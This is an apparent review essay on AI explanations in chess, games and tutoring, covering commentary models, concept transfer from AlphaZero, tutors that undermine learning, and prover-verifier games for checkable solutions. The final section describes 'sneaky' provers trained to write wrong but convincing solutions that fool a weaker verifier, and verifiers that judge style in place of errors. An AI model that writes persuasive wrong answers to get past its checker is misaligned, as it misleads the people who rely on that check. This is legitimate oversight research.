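Harini S I and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference by showing commentary from both versions to 12 club players rated at least 1700. Each player compared the two texts for 15 positions, for a total of 180 judgements. They preferred LLAMIA's text in 72.2% of these and had no preference in 10%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave LLAMIA 4.30 for accuracy and 4.20 for insight, compared with 3.20 and 2.50 for LLAMIA-Verb.

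The players seem to have found the text-only commentary shallower and less accurate. The researchers emphasise that the gap in insight is larger than the gap in accuracy, and describe the two versions' factual accuracy as comparable, but the accuracy gap of 1.10 on a five-point scale is large.

The players also read commentary from each system and estimated which side stood better, on a scale from −3 to 3. Harini S I and colleagues compared these estimates with Stockfish's evaluations. In simple positions, the correlation was 0.82 with LLAMIA's commentary and 0.79 with LLAMIA-Verb's. In complex positions, it was 0.69 with LLAMIA's commentary and 0.28 with LLAMIA-Verb's, compared with 0.15 without commentary.

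This is better evidence than a preference because it depends on what readers could work out rather than what they liked. But it rests on only five complex positions. A text can also help with this task by stating that White is much better, without explaining why. The study doesn't show whether the readers could have found the next move or recognised the same idea in another game.

LLAMIA provides some evidence that strength and explanation can rise together. When the researchers replaced Leela's network with weaker versions and retrained the model, the score for game commentary fell steadily with the engine's rating:

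| Engine's approximate rating without search | Commentary score |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.52 |
| 2200 | 0.62 |
| 2290 | 0.66 |
| 2500 | 0.71 |
| 2810 | 0.75 |

The stronger networks were mostly larger, and some had a different design, so strength may not be the only cause. The score also came from the same kind of GPT-4o rating that served as the reward in training, so the model had been trained to score well on it. The players' preferences suggest that it also learned something more useful. LLAMIA's training rewarded the commentary itself, while QUEEN's filter checked only the moves. This may be why a stronger engine led to better text in LLAMIA, while strong play came with false concepts in QUEEN.

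### Testing whether a reason applies elsewhere

Preferences and model judges both reward text that sounds right, so Press and Golubev looked for a test that a false or irrelevant reason would fail. They require each reason to be a motif, a property that a position either has or lacks, such as "the player to move has more material". A language model writes the motif as a short computer program so that another program can check it on any board.

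The test starts with a position from a master game in which one move keeps an advantage of about a pawn and another loses it. Stockfish plays on from both moves in several ways and produces three groups of positions:

- Positives follow the better move and keep the advantage.
- Negatives follow the weaker move and don't have the advantage.
- Nearby negatives start in the same way as a positive, but the player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

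A good motif is true of the positives and false of both other groups. The language model sees four positives and four negatives, but no nearby negatives. The program then checks its motif on eight new positions from each group. If $a_+$, $a_-$ and $a_{\text{near}}$ are the shares of correct answers, the generalization score is

$$G = \min(a_+,\, a_-,\, a_{\text{near}}).$$

The nearby negatives catch accidental differences. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, Black has a pawn on d6 after the better move but not after the weaker one, so the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positives from the negatives perfectly. But the pawn is still there after a later mistake loses the advantage, so it can't be the reason for the advantage. A motif that is right on 8 of 8 positives, 7 of 8 negatives and 2 of 8 nearby negatives has an average accuracy of 71% but a score of only 25%.

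When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for motifs, the results were poor. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% over 100 starting positions and GPT-5.6-Sol 6.2%. The best of eight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 17.3%. Many motifs described the particular board. One from Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

Their own method, BinProp, makes the model search for general ideas before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from games between strong Lichess players. In half of them the player to move has an advantage of between 1.25 and 2.5 pawns, and in the other half the opponent does. The model proposes a motif $f$, and a program calculates

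$$\Delta(f) = P(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{winning}) - P(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{losing}).$$

The motif "having more material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif if its $\Delta$ is above one point and it doesn't largely repeat one already in the collection. Otherwise, the program sends the model feedback on what went wrong. The model makes 100 attempts in total. To explain a move, the program picks the motifs in the collection that best fit the example positions and have a large $\Delta$, and a language model turns them into sentences.

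BinProp raised Fable 5's score from 3.1% to 29.6%, the highest of any model, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 6.2% to 20.5%. All eight models improved, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 4.2 points could be due to chance. The method also raised every model's score in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In draughts it helped seven of the eight models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

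A meaningless rule that labeled boards effectively at random would average about 35% on this measure. It would be right about half the time in each of the three groups, and the score is the lowest of the three results. Direct prompting scores far below this because its motifs are consistently wrong about one group, usually the nearby negatives. BinProp's motifs are wrong less consistently, but their average of 29.6% is still below 35%, so any evidence that they explain something has to come from other tests.

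In the first of two tests by Press and Golubev, 15 titled players saw pairs of explanations from the same model, one from BinProp and one from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They chose the explanation that better explained why a position favoured White or Black.

| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% | 60.8% |
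| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% | 68.4% |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% | 77.5% |

The preference for BinProp is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval for all questions runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. The interval for only the questions on which players agreed also includes an even split. The evidence for a preference for the higher-scoring explanation is slightly stronger, since its interval excludes an even split on the questions where players agreed. Two players who saw the same pair chose the same explanation only 63% of the time, which limits how well any score could predict their choices.

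The other test concerns the link between explanation and move quality. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs from the best collections and turned each set into a simple evaluator that adds up the weights of the motifs that are true. They then measured how often each evaluator ranked a continuation of Stockfish's best move above a continuation of a weaker one. Sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

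Here better reasons go with better judgement because the reasons are used to pick the better continuation. Some of the correlation is built in, since both measures give higher scores to motifs that are true after Stockfish's best move and false after a weaker one. The result is also about the strength of a ten-part formula that no one would use to play, so it doesn't show that a stronger engine is easier to explain, or that a language model that plays better will find better motifs.

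The test scores the computer program, not the sentences that people read, which a language model writes afterwards. It doesn't measure faithfulness to the engine either.

A motif can generalize well and still be hard to understand. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas, and one is called "Consolidated queenless material lead or dual margin-trump parity edge". A motif like this can be true for different reasons in different positions, so a student who learns that it applies still has to find out why. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 29.1%, almost the same as Fable 5, and 20 of its 30 motifs contain a single idea. Simpler motifs don't necessarily score much worse, then, but the test doesn't reward a model for producing them.

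A low score doesn't make an explanation useless either. Press and Golubev had Fable 5 write plans of the kind Cui and colleagues used, and these scored only 2.4% on their test. Yet such plans had helped students and a language model choose better moves in chess puzzles. A plan describes what to do in one position, including how to answer the opponent's likely replies, so many of its details may not apply to other positions. Whether it is a good explanation depends on whether the player wants to win the current game or to understand later games.

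## Whether people play and learn better after an explanation

People can like an explanation, and even agree with it, without playing better afterwards. In the 1980s Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning partly by what people could do after a program taught them what it had learned. Michie was interested in chess endgames, where a program can play perfectly in ways no person could copy.

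### The human window

In the chess endgame of king and rook against king, the three pieces can be placed in at most 64 × 63 × 62, or about 250,000, ways. One program can store the best move for every position in a table and play instantly. Another can store only the rules of chess and search ahead until it finds a checkmate, which may be 16 moves away. People can't memorise the table or search that far, so they win with a few simple rules, such as using the rook to confine the enemy king to a smaller and smaller part of the board.

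Michie used the term "human window" for the range of methods that people can follow. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) attributes the window's limits to how much the brain can compute and store. Early programs that learned endgames often produced methods outside this window. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes chess endgame decision trees so complex that experts had trouble understanding them.

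In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning, each more demanding than the one before:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a set of rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone.

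*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that most modern machine learning, including AlphaGo, is only "weak" by these criteria. The label is unrelated to how well a program plays.

The comparison in the third criterion comes from the summary in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018). A student who studies fifty solved puzzles will probably improve without any explanation, so to show that an explanation helped, a researcher needs a second group that studies the same puzzles without one.

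### Explanations that made people play worse

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits a 2018 paper by Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Their program learned logical rules from a set of examples. People who read the rules classified new examples more accurately than people could from the original examples alone.

Ai and colleagues extended this work to a game and looked for harm as well as benefit. Let $C$ be the average accuracy on new problems of people who have studied only examples, and $C_{ex}$ the accuracy of people who have also studied an explanation. The effect of the explanation is

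$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C.$$

$E_{ex}$ measures how much a listener gains compared with other people who had the same examples. The explanation is beneficial if $E_{ex}$ is positive and harmful if $E_{ex}$ is negative.

Most adults already know noughts and crosses, so the researchers disguised it as the Island Game. The board has nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations exactly match the lines in noughts and crosses, but they are hard to recognise.

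A program learned how to win this game and expressed its strategy in rules. The rules refer to pairs, where a pair is two of a player's own marks in a line whose third place is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

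Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five of each kind. They then practised on nine more and learned which moves were right. One group also saw explanations, in words and on the board, of why the right move won and the wrong one didn't. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low.

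The explanations made no clear difference on positions that could be won in one move. They improved performance on wins in two moves (p = 0.028, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 3% of such experiments). People who had seen explanations did worse on wins in three moves (p = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit, which wouldn't pass the usual 5% threshold after a correction for testing three kinds of position.

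Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with two limits, which they call a cognitive window. The first limit is on how complicated a strategy people can learn. If the learner has $m$ patterns for building rules, $p$ basic concepts and up to $j$ conditions in each rule, the number of possible strategies with $n$ rules is about

$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}.$$

For the Island Game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, which gives $32^n$ possible strategies with $n$ rules. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group could handle about two rules and a small group of students about four, which correspond to roughly a thousand and a million possible strategies. Nobody gave a good written description of the full strategy for winning in three moves, which has seven rules, corresponding to about 34 billion possible strategies.

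The other limit is that a rule helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in two moves saves work because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. With the rule for winning in one move, the player still has to find the line to complete, so the rule saves no work.

The researchers estimated the first limit from the same experiment that showed the harm, so that experiment doesn't test the limit independently. Still, someone who half remembers a long rule could plausibly do worse than someone who just looks at the board. The effects also depend on the players. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, Ai and colleagues found no consistent effect. They suggest that the adults already knew the game too well and that the German schoolchildren in one trial received too much information.

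In these experiments, people had helped to write the explanations. Ai and colleagues adjusted the wording of the program's rules by hand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) notes that every earlier system of this kind relied on templates that experts had written for a particular subject. The paper tested text from language models instead and concluded that such explanations were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Language models have improved since, so this result may no longer hold.

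### Playing with a plan at hand

In Cui and colleagues' experiment, students scored higher on chess puzzles when they had a written plan in front of them, whether it came from a chess manual or from o3. They could keep reading the plan, so they didn't have to remember it.

To produce o3's plans, the researchers built a small tree of moves for each puzzle. The tree contained only the engine's best move at each of the solver's turns, and up to three of the engine's top replies at each of the opponent's. If the solver has three moves and the opponent two, the tree has at most nine lines. o3 then described the tree in ordinary language. It had to leave out some details but still explain what to do if the opponent didn't play the expected move.

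The test checks for this by trying up to three opponent replies at each turn and continuing with the one the player handles worst.

Cui and colleagues compare this to testing a strategy in rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but always loses to one who plays paper. A test against a single opponent can miss such a weakness. Their test tries only three replies, so it can miss weaknesses too. A player's score is therefore an upper limit on how well the player would do against the opponent hardest for that player.

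Twenty-five of the 30 students reported a rating on the website Chess.com. Perfect play would have scored 0.722.

| Rating | No plan | Manual's plan | o3's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| 801–1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| 1301–2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |

With the manual's plan, the middle group did about as well as the strongest group did without a plan. The manual helped more than o3's text in every group, but the groups were small and the differences may be due to chance. Even with a plan, all three groups fell well short of perfect play. Someone who reads a correct plan still has to recognise when each part applies.

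When o3 played from its own plans, it solved the puzzles perfectly if the opponent always played the engine's top reply. When the opponent could choose among up to three replies, its score fell from 0.722 to 0.619. The plans therefore covered the expected line completely but were less reliable for other replies.

The researchers also had language models play 100 other puzzles to find out what a plan needs to contain. A perfect score on these puzzles was 0.877.

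| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of relevant chess concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| The tree of moves as data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same description after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |

Hints that a puzzle involved a fork or an exposed king didn't help o3, because these terms don't specify a move. They helped the weaker model somewhat, but much less than a description of the actual moves did. A comment that only names such concepts may be accurate but of little use to someone choosing a move.

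Putting the tree into words lost a little information at first, but o3's score recovered fully after another copy of o3 criticised the text and the writer revised it. Revision worked only when the critic understood chess well enough. When the weaker model wrote and revised its own descriptions, the revisions lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678.

The experiment shows that a written plan can improve someone's moves. It does not show that the reader learned anything from the plan, because the researchers did not give the students another puzzle after taking the plans away.

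### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested people without help at hand in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They wanted to find chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people had not, and to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a pattern of weights on these numbers. They looked for such patterns in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because these positions probably involve something the program learned late in training.

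From each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and several worse ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's list after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the list at the same point of a worse line. The researchers looked for a set of weights $v$, most of them zero, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results. The weights then pick out something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. When AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

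This method produces many patterns, including familiar ideas and coincidences specific to one position. To remove the useless ones, the researchers tested whether they could teach each pattern to another network. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the pattern. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions, then tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a second copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

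The copy that practised on the relevant positions improved faster. For the ideas shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that AlphaZero took 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training to reach. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

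Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas. They received no verbal explanation, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
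|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, scored the same on three and did worse on two.

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move matters because in one continuation White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only if the pawn has moved to h6 and left Black's king more exposed. The grandmaster solved none of the four initial puzzles based on this idea, but two of the four later ones.

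Another idea was to value space above material. Before the training, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on this idea, but in a later puzzle the same grandmaster rejected the right move because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that after the training the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

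The study had no control group of grandmasters. The student networks were compared with a counterpart that practised on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero lines before taking the second test. The players' scores may have improved because they learned to look for strange moves, or because the later puzzles were easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores don't show directly how much better the grandmasters would play in a game.

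If the improvement is real, AlphaZero meets Michie's requirement to teach without meeting the requirement to state what it has learned. The researchers tried to describe the bishop idea in words, but warned that their description might not capture its full depth. The method didn't weaken AlphaZero's play, because the researchers studied the finished program without retraining it to be clearer. However, most of the candidate ideas failed the teaching test even when the student was another network, which limited how much the researchers could pass on.

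### When help replaces practice

The grandmasters had to choose a move before they saw AlphaZero's, but students who use a chatbot can usually ask for the answer first. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how this affects learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics classes. Some practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had neither.

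According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users did not keep a comparable advantage after practice, so practice scores were a poor guide to learning with either program.

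PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied answers from GPT Base even when the answers were wrong, while GPT Tutor made students attempt the problems themselves. The students who used GPT Base also misjudged how much they had learned, so a student's opinion of an explanation is unreliable evidence that it taught them anything.

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) describes a similar experiment in chess. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), the 216 participants were chess club members who had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They used a training app at home for 12 weeks. Everyone received the same automatic tips, but one of the two groups could also press a button to reveal a good move (Poulidis, *Research platform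 overview*).

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the group with only the automatic tips improved by 64% and the group with the button by 30%. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the players with the button knew they relied on it too much but used it more and more over the weeks. Both groups had help from AI, so the experiment shows the effect of adding answers on request. It doesn't show how much either group would have learned without AI, or that explanations are harmful, because the button revealed a move without explaining it.

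The effect of feedback also seems to depend on when players seek it. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, analysed data on 52,000 users of an online chess platform. Users played better after AI feedback on their failures and worse after feedback on their successes, but they were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. Because they chose when to ask, other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

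A much larger study of schools has the same weakness. Stromberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* adds that the full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The researchers compared students who had started using AI with others who hadn't yet, so the estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Still, the two-year delay suggests that short experiments can miss some of the harm.

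People can also learn well from text written by a language model. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people studied mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for the group without help. It also gained more than the tutor group, but that difference could have been due to chance. The help included worked solutions, so showing someone a solution doesn't always prevent learning. It may matter more whether the student studies the solution or only copies the answer.

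### Training a tutor not to give the answer

Developers usually train language models to solve problems, and a model that is good at this tends to solve them for the student. GPT Tutor's developers tried to prevent this by giving the model instructions. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective instead.

Their tutor was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. For each mathematics problem, the two held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation the student model answered the problem several times. Let $r_{\text{sol}}$ be the share of these answers that were correct. A third model then judged whether the tutor had avoided giving the answer away and had been helpful. If it accepted the conversation on every check, $r_{\text{ped}}$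 was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The tutor's reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1),$$

so a tutor that failed any of the checks lost $\lambda$ points.

Suppose a student is right 90% of the time after a tutor states the answer and 40% of the time after the tutor gives hints. With $\lambda = 0$, stating the answer earns a reward of 0.90 and hinting earns 0.40. With $\lambda = 0.75$, stating the answer earns 0.15, so the tutor learns to hint. In general, stating the answer earns more than hinting only if it raises the student's success rate by more than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, no conversation that fails a check can earn as much as one that passes.

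The researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several values of $\lambda$ and tested each one on 500 new problems. The table shows how much the student model's success rate rose after the conversation, how often the tutor gave away the answer, and a teaching-quality score from a model not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate (points) | Answer given away | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
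| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Rewarding only the student's correct answers produced a tutor that gave away the answer nine times out of ten. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of conversations with a revealed answer by 64 points, while the rise in the success rate shrank by only 5. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the share by only another 20 points, while the rise in the success rate shrank by almost 10 more.

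Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say these tutors trace a trade-off frontier, where a tutor can improve on one aim only by doing worse on the other. The tutor with $\lambda = 1$ isn't on the frontier, because the one with $\lambda = 1.25$ did better on both aims. The differences between neighbouring values of $\lambda$ may therefore partly reflect chance in training. The original model was well short of the frontier, since every tutor in the table with a positive $\lambda$ helped the student more and gave away fewer answers.

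The success rate on one axis of this trade-off comes from having the student model answer the same problem again with the conversation still available. The student can simply repeat an answer that the tutor has revealed, so the rate doesn't measure learning. The teaching score measures whether the tutor follows principles that usually help people learn, not whether anyone has learned. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would come later, use different problems and involve real students. GPT Base improved practice scores but lowered later ones, which shows why a later test matters.

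Learning to teach had a smaller effect on the tutor's own problem-solving ability, and the effect depended on the training method. A version with a stricter penalty lost 0.7 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 1.8 points on the harder MATH500. Another version, which could plan its replies in hidden notes, lost 1.5 points on GSM8K but gained 1.4 on MATH500. Training the original model to imitate conversations that the judge had accepted instead lowered its scores by about 7 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH500.

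Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the model's ability to reason, but their results on a separate tutoring benchmark are less favourable. The original model solved 87% of the benchmark's mathematics problems, compared with 86% for the tutor with $\lambda = 0$, 79% for $\lambda = 0.75$ and 83% for $\lambda = 1.25$.

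## Solutions trained to be easy to check

A student learning from a tutor has to solve problems, which is often harder than checking a proposed solution. For example, a person who can't factor a very large number can still multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. If a strong model writes solutions that a weaker listener can check reliably, the listener can use its answers without having to trust the model.

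### Completeness and soundness

Researchers call the model that writes solutions the prover and the weaker model that judges them the verifier. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right final answer to problem $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define checkability by two conditions on a prover $h$:

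$$\text{Completeness:}\quad c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1 \quad\text{for every } x,$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad c(x,h'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,h'(x)) = 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } h' \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Completeness means the prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts the solution. Soundness means no prover in the family $\mathcal{H}$, which contains models of the same kind as $h$, can make the verifier accept a wrong solution. Both conditions are needed because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or be sound but useless by rejecting everything. Neural networks can meet these conditions only approximately, so researchers measure how often the verifier accepts correct solutions and how hard it is to fool.

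The definition covers only the text of the solution, so a checkable solution doesn't have to be a faithful explanation. "Correct" also refers only to the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, looked for a way to train both networks together. Their game uses questions with a yes-or-no answer $y$. The prover sees the question $x$ and sends a message $z$, and the verifier then gives each answer a probability $p_v$. Training lowers these two losses:

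$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y \mid x,z)], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x,z)].$$

The verifier is rewarded for giving the right answer, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes. Both benefit from good evidence when the right answer is yes, but the prover benefits from misleading evidence when it is no, so the verifier has to learn which kinds of evidence a prover can't fake.

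Whether this produces a useful method of proof depends on which network commits to a strategy first. If the prover goes first, the verifier can adapt to the prover's strategy, and any informative message will help the verifier recognise the cases where the answer is no. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the two choose at the same time, a good method of proof is stable, but so is an arrangement in which the verifier ignores every message.

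Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, before it sees the question, the game's stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound ones. This is because the prover's best response to a strict verifier is to send real evidence whenever it exists.

They tested the idea on 10-by-10 grids of red and blue squares, each containing a small plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was a given colour. It could see only part of the grid, but the prover could tell it where to look. When the answer was yes, the prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the answer was no, the prover sent the location of the most convincing imitation it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it.

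High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence of soundness, since the verifier might have relied on an accidental habit in the prover's messages. The researchers therefore stopped training the verifier and tried to fool it, first by optimising the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, stayed at 0.99 or higher. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

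### Training a language model to be checked

Kirchner and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, applied the game to grade-school word problems in mathematics. Their prover and verifier were language models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training as the prover. Each round of the game had three steps:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier trains on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. It learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
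2. A fresh copy of the prover trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier. Its instructions assign it either a "helpful" role, in which it should write correct and convincing solutions, or a "sneaky" role, in which it should write wrong but convincing ones.
3. Solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

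The reward combines correctness with the verifier's score. The prover writes several solutions to the same problem, and the program subtracts their average score from each one. Call the result $V'$. A solution fits the role if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0.\end{cases}$$

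For example, four solutions might earn these rewards:

| Solution | $V'$ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3.0 | −1 | −1 |

An outcome reward would score the two correct solutions equally. This reward penalises the helpful prover for the less convincing one, just as it does for an unconvincing wrong solution. If the prover can solve some problems only in ways that are hard for the verifier to follow, this reward may discourage it from solving them at all.

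The researchers also tried the kind of reward their theory requires, which always ranks solutions that fit the role above those that don't, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of looking for errors.

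### The first measurement of the legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model with an outcome reward alone. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put this model's accuracy at about 80%, compared with about 60% for the model trained to be checkable. This 20-percentage-point difference was the first measurement of the legibility tax, a term Kirchner and colleagues took from their co-author Jan Leike.

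According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), checkability training improved the model's accuracy at mathematics half as much as training for correctness alone. Together with the rounded accuracies, this would put the original model at about 40%.

The researchers hired 75 contractors to test whether people could check the solutions, and gave them 45 seconds for each solution. The contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether they were right. The researchers dropped four contractors whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

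The contractors judged solutions from the original model reliably. They were slower with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's.

The game therefore kept the model's solutions about as easy to check as they were at the start. The original model had learned from mathematics written by humans, which may be why its solutions were already easy to judge. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old and Shawna is three times as old. The original model wrote that Shawna is $3^2 = 9$, which works only because Aliya's age happens to equal the multiplier. After five rounds, the model wrote $3 \times 3 = 9$ and explained whose age each number was.

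With a 45-second limit, a reader may fail to judge a solution because it is confusing or because it is too long to read in time, and the model trained for correctness wrote longer solutions. The limit is realistic for someone who has to check many answers, but the results don't show how well people would judge the solutions if they had five minutes.

The selection of problems may also have exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded problems for which they had only correct or only wrong solutions. A more accurate model gets more of the easy problems right every time, so the problems that remain may be harder. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

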